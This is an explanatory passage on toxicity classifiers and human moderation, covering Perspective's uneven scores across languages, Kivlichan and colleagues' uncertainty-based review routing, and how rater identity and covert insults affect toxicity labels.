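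Translation software may have softened the tweets, which could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) scored posts in the original Portuguese to avoid this problem, citing evidence that translation into English lowers the scores of highly toxic comments in particular. But Nogara and colleagues found almost no change in scores when they translated Italian tweets into English. When they translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, even though encyclopaedia entries are rarely abusive in any language.

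The cause is unknown. A few exact scores made up more than a tenth of the German results, which suggests a fault in the model or in how Jigsaw processed its output. It is unclear which model Nogara and colleagues were testing, because they collected their scores in 2022 and 2023 and Jigsaw had said it would move the remaining languages to Charformer over time.

Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to report its performance separately for each language. That would help, but AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so reporting it for each language might not reveal the German problem. A site that uses one threshold for all its languages would still remove too much German text.

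*HateDay* (2024) compared languages on ordinary posts. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues drew 20,000 random tweets from a single day in September 2022 for each of eight languages and four countries, and had three people label every tweet for hate speech. On average, 0.7% were hateful. They measured average precision, roughly the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, averaged over thresholds from strict to loose. A random ranking would score about 0.7%.

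Perspective's identity attack score was 37.7% in French, 34.1% in Spanish, 18.8% in German and 10.2% in Arabic. It was only 10.1% in English, although most of Jigsaw's labelled data is in English, so a shortage of training data cannot be the whole explanation. The measure also depends on how common hate speech is. Perspective scored 42.9% on tweets from India, of which 1.7% were hateful, and 9.1% on tweets from Kenya, of which 0.2% were. It scored 58.9% in English on the datasets academics usually test on. Its scores on ordinary tweets were low, but they were still higher than those of the open-source hate speech models in every language except German.

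## Moderators and raters: the people around the classifier

A news site can run every comment through a classifier, but its moderators have time to read only some of them. In a 2021 study, Kivlichan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which comments to send to moderators. The usual way is to send those with the highest toxicity scores, and the other is to send those the model is least sure about. Either way, the model decides the rest alone. The study assumes that moderators can always tell which comments are toxic, but Kivlichan's later work with raters gives reason to doubt that people agree on this.

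### Two ways to rank comments

Kivlichan and colleagues measure a model's uncertainty about a comment as p(1 − p), where p is the model's estimate of the probability that the comment is toxic. Uncertainty peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and shrinks to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The table ranks five invented comments by p and by uncertainty.

| Score (p) | p(1 − p) | Rank by toxicity | Rank by uncertainty |
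|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 5 | 4 |

If moderators can read only two of these comments, ranking by toxicity gives them the ones scoring 0.98 and 0.80, while ranking by uncertainty gives them the ones scoring 0.55 and 0.40. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities and the site flags everything above 0.5. The model will be wrong about 2% of comments scoring 0.98 but 45% of those scoring 0.55, so moderators who read the uncertain ones will find more mistakes.

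A model's score can be uncertain because raters disagree about similar comments, which more training data will not settle. It can also be uncertain because a comment contains slang or a misspelling that the training data lacked. A single model may still give such a comment a confident score, but averaging the scores of several versions of the model helps expose the uncertainty. If five versions score a comment at 0.9 and five at 0.1, the average is 0.5, which puts the comment at the top of the uncertainty ranking even though each version's score was fairly confident.

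### What review adds to accuracy

Kivlichan and colleagues define Review Efficiency (RE) as the share of reviewed comments that the model would have misclassified. The review fraction is the share of all comments that the model is allowed to send to moderators.

After review, a comment has the right label if the model was right about it or if a moderator corrected it. The comments that the model got right make up its accuracy. The corrected ones are a share RE of the reviewed comments, so as a share of all comments they equal the review fraction times RE. Adding the two gives:

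Accuracy with review = model accuracy + review fraction × RE

A model that is 92% accurate makes 800 errors on 10,000 comments. If moderators review 500 of the comments, a review fraction of 5%, and the model was wrong about 40% of those, they fix 200 errors and raise accuracy to 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.94. Their other 300 reviews only confirm the model's decisions, and the remaining 600 errors are in comments they never saw.

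RE must eventually fall as moderators review more comments. With 800 errors in total, a team that reviewed 2,000 comments could not have an RE above 40%, even if it found every error.

### Training on Wikipedia, testing on news comments

The study simulates a site that applies a ready-made classifier to a different kind of discussion. Kivlichan and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia talk-page comments from 2004 to 2015, then tested them first on other Wikipedia talk-page comments and then on Civil Comments. The second test involves distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. They named the benchmark CoToMoD, for "Collaborative Toxicity Moderation in the Wild".

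All five methods they compared start from BERT.

| Method | How it arrives at p | AUC on Wikipedia | AUC on Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | Uses one model's score | 0.973 | 0.780 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Averages ten runs, each with random parts of the network switched off | 0.973 | 0.781 |
| Deep ensemble | Averages ten separately trained models | 0.974 | 0.785 |
| SNGP | Alters BERT so that it is less sure about text unlike its training data | 0.974 | 0.770 |
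| SNGP ensemble | Averages several SNGP models | 0.974 | 0.775 |

Every method's AUC fell by about 0.19 or 0.20 when it was tested on news comments. (The paper's text gives a drop of about 0.28, which does not match its results table.) The source of the training data seems to matter a great deal. For the 2022 study of raters, Kivlichan and his co-authors trained a BERT model on only 25,500 comments, all from Civil Comments, and it reached an AUC of 0.90 on that dataset's test comments. The comparison is loose because that model had first been trained on other online conversations.

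Ordinary BERT's accuracy, by contrast, rose from about 92% on the Wikipedia comments to 96% on the news comments, but only because toxic comments were rarer in the news data. By the study's count, a model that labeled every news comment harmless would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kivlichan and colleagues therefore prefer to judge the whole system by an AUC calculated after a simulated moderator has corrected the reviewed comments.

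### Results of the two strategies

Reviewing by uncertainty raised RE by more than 30 percentage points and the system's AUC by about 0.01. The AUC gain was small because moderators saw so few comments. At a review fraction of 1%, 30 more points of RE adds only 30 corrections per 10,000 comments. Even so, on the Wikipedia comments, switching to the uncertainty ranking improved the system's AUC more than switching between any of the models, at every review fraction from 0.1% to 20%.

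The Brier score, a common test of a model's probabilities, was a poor guide to which model would work best with moderators. It is the average squared difference between the model's score and the correct label (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless). On the Wikipedia comments, the SNGP ensemble had a slightly worse Brier score than the other four models, yet its uncertainty was the best at identifying its own errors. Choosing comments for review only requires ranking errors above correct decisions by uncertainty, regardless of the exact scores.

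Ranking by toxicity caught up with ranking by uncertainty in RE when moderators could review more comments. Toxicity ranking starts with the comments the model is surest are toxic, which include few mistakes. Further down, moderators reach comments scoring just above the threshold, many of which the model wrongly flagged. Uncertainty ranking divides moderators' time between comments just above and just below the threshold. Kivlichan and colleagues think the model wrongly flagged harmless comments more often than it missed toxic ones, so reading everything it flagged eventually turned up more errors.

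Ranking comments by toxicity gave better accuracy only when moderators reviewed more than about 10% of comments on Wikipedia, or about 2% on Civil Comments. The threshold was lower on Civil Comments because fewer comments there were toxic, so moderators got through the high-scoring ones sooner.

By the formula above, a higher RE for the same model always means higher accuracy. Beyond the crossing point, a site that counts all errors equally should therefore rank by toxicity. Ranking by uncertainty gave a higher system AUC throughout. Moderators who start from the highest toxicity scores correct false alarms, but they don't reach the toxic comments the model missed until they have read everything it flagged.

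The crossing point also depends on how the study counted toxic comments. It classed 2.5% of Civil Comments as toxic, while Borkan and colleagues reported 8%. The study probably used a stricter cutoff, though it does not state one. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) set the cutoff at half the raters and found 159,782 toxic comments, again about 8%. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) also describes a cutoff at half but gives 5.9%, perhaps because it treated even splits as harmless.

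Under a stricter cutoff, a comment that 60% of raters called toxic could count as harmless, and flagging it would count as a false alarm. Ranking by toxicity is good at finding false alarms, so it might have taken longer to catch up if the cutoff had been half of the raters.

Kivlichan and colleagues also tried focal loss, a training method that gives less weight to easy examples, most of which are harmless comments. It raised ordinary BERT's AUC on Civil Comments from 0.78 to 0.80, and the two strategies no longer crossed, although they performed equally at 2%. But it made the model's uncertainty a worse predictor of its errors.

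### When the model is confident or the moderator is wrong

The experiments used a simulated moderator that always gave the correct label, which makes review look better than it would be in practice. If moderators mislabelled a share e of the comments they read, the gain in accuracy would shrink from review fraction × RE to review fraction × (RE − e). In the earlier example, moderators who were wrong 10% of the time would bring accuracy to 93.5% instead of 94%. If they were wrong 40% of the time, as often as the model was on those comments, review would not improve accuracy. The uncertainty ranking is more vulnerable to this problem because it selects more comments on which people disagree.

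Ranking comments by uncertainty also hides the model's confident mistakes from moderators. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that a model may learn to treat certain words or dialects as signs of toxicity and then be confidently wrong about reclaimed slurs, or about comments that quote abuse in order to oppose it. A harmless comment that scores 0.95 for this reason has an uncertainty of only 0.05. Ranking by toxicity would put it near the front of the queue, where a moderator could correct the error, but ranking by uncertainty would leave the model to flag it. A site that adopted the uncertainty ranking to save its moderators' time could therefore end up with fewer errors overall but more of the bias that the 2019 challenge was meant to reduce.

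On sites where only moderators can remove comments, a clearly abusive comment scoring 0.99 would stay up under the uncertainty ranking because no moderator would be asked to review it. For these sites, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest having moderators review a mixture of high-scoring and uncertain comments, but they did not test this approach.

### Raters from different groups

Raters produce the labels used to judge whether a model or a moderator was "right". *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, which Kivlichan wrote with Nitesh Goyal, Rachel Rosen and Lucy Vasserman, tested whether a rater's identity changes those labels. A contractor recruited three separate pools of raters aged 18 to 35 in the United States: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who were neither.

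All three pools rated the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. Five people from each pool rated each comment, for a total of 382,500 ratings. To limit the raters' exposure to abuse, the researchers chose only 30% of the comments from those Perspective scored above 0.6.

The table shows each group's odds of applying a label relative to the control pool's, where 1 means no difference. The figures are the study's odds ratios, inverted to make the control pool the baseline.

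| Label | LGBTQ raters | African American raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

These differences are small except for threats. But averages hide much of the disagreement because it ran in both directions. On about 12% of comments, a group's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-point scale. One commenter said a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and the victims white. All the African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another wrote, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five control raters called that toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did.

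Among comments with this much disagreement, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the averages matched. The researchers take this as support for using raters from the groups concerned. The result is suggestive, but five raters are few, and two pools drawn from the same population would also differ by a point on some comments, probably more often on contentious subjects. The study had no second control pool for measuring how often that happens.

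The researchers then trained a BERT model on each pool's ratings. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, the model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the control model and 0.66 for Perspective. On Civil Comments, the same model came last with 0.87, behind the control model at 0.90 and Perspective at 0.97. General raters had labelled the Civil Comments test data, so part of that gap may reflect the LGBTQ raters' disagreement with them. Training on one group's labels also did not help every group. The model trained on African American raters' labels gave fewer false alarms for "Muslim" than the control model but more for "gay" and "queer".

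### A larger survey

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), which Kivlichan did not co-author, found larger differences. In the study, 17,280 people in the United States rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. With other traits held constant, LGBTQ participants had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic. If someone would otherwise call 20% of comments toxic, that ratio would raise the share to 29%, compared with 21% for the 2022 study's ratio of 1.04.

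People who considered religion very important had odds 1.84 times those of people who did not consider it important. Having been a target of online abuse multiplied the odds by 1.48, but having seen others abused multiplied them by 0.78, perhaps because people get used to seeing abuse.

The two studies used different comments and scales, which may explain much of the gap. The contractor in the 2022 study also gave candidates a 50-question test and kept those whose answers best matched the expected ones. The test avoided ambiguous questions about the groups in the study, but it may still have favoured people who shared Jigsaw's view of toxicity.

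At least one of the five raters disagreed with the others on 85% of the survey's comments. That figure overstates disagreement on ordinary comments, because Kumar and colleagues chose more comments from the range of Perspective scores where people had disagreed most in a pilot.

They propose giving each person their own threshold for Perspective's scores. This raised accuracy from 37% to 68% in predicting which comments someone would want hidden, while thresholds for whole demographic groups helped much less. But the 37% baseline is weak because the best shared threshold, by the measure they used, hid nearly everything, and only 35% of what it hid was unwanted. A filter that hid nothing would have been right about 65% of the time, only slightly less often than the personal thresholds.

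### Covert insults and comparisons

Raters can also miss offence that is only implied. *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing* (Nario, Lees and colleagues, including Kivlichan, 2021) describes how the team collected the labels for implicit offence in Civil Comments. They chose comments that mentioned an identity and that some raters, but no more than 40%, had called toxic. At first, 43% of raters got even a plain insult, "Peter is an idiot", wrong. That share fell to 5% after the team added questions asking raters to think of openly toxic words and of communities that a phrase might demean.

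In the finished data, 38% of ratings were "covertly offensive". A model trained on these ratings reached an AUC of only 0.59 on test comments from the same set, compared with 0.52 for a model trained without them. It did better on a separate set of social media posts, reaching 0.78 compared with the other model's 0.67. The new model gave covertly toxic comments higher scores on average, but this proves little, because it also raised the score of a harmless remark about wrestling from 0.02 to 0.29.

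*Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* (2026) uses AI agents to generate such material instead of searching for it. One agent describes an openly toxic scene, and another replaces the obvious cues, such as knives or drugs, with innocent-looking objects. This produces plenty of examples, but they may not resemble what people post.

In its fourth Kaggle challenge, in 2021, Jigsaw tried to work around differences in people's standards for toxicity. Raters chose the more harmful of two comments, and entrants had to score about 14,000 comments so that the order matched those choices. A strict rater and a lenient one can agree on which comment is worse even if they disagree on whether either is toxic. The method doesn't set a threshold for toxicity, so a site would still have to choose one. Jigsaw's overview of the challenge doesn't list any organisers, and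 it is unconfirmed whether Kivlichan was involved.

### Raters without a record

If a rater's background affects the labels, people who use a dataset need to know who labelled it. Hartmann and colleagues' complaint that Jigsaw published too little about its raters therefore applies to more than dialect bias. Without that information, nobody can check whether a group was missing from the raters of Civil Comments, or whether its members saw comments about the group differently than other raters did.

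The 2022 study shows that a company can publish more about its ratings without exposing the raters. The contractor kept the raters' personal details, and the researchers received the ratings under pseudonyms. The researchers released every individual rating along with the pool it came from, so others can train a model on one group's judgments or look for comments that the groups rate differently. But the release covers only 25,500 of about two million comments.

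*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) studies language models that label toxicity in place of human raters. At least two of the seven classifiers it used for comparison were trained on the older Civil Comments labels.
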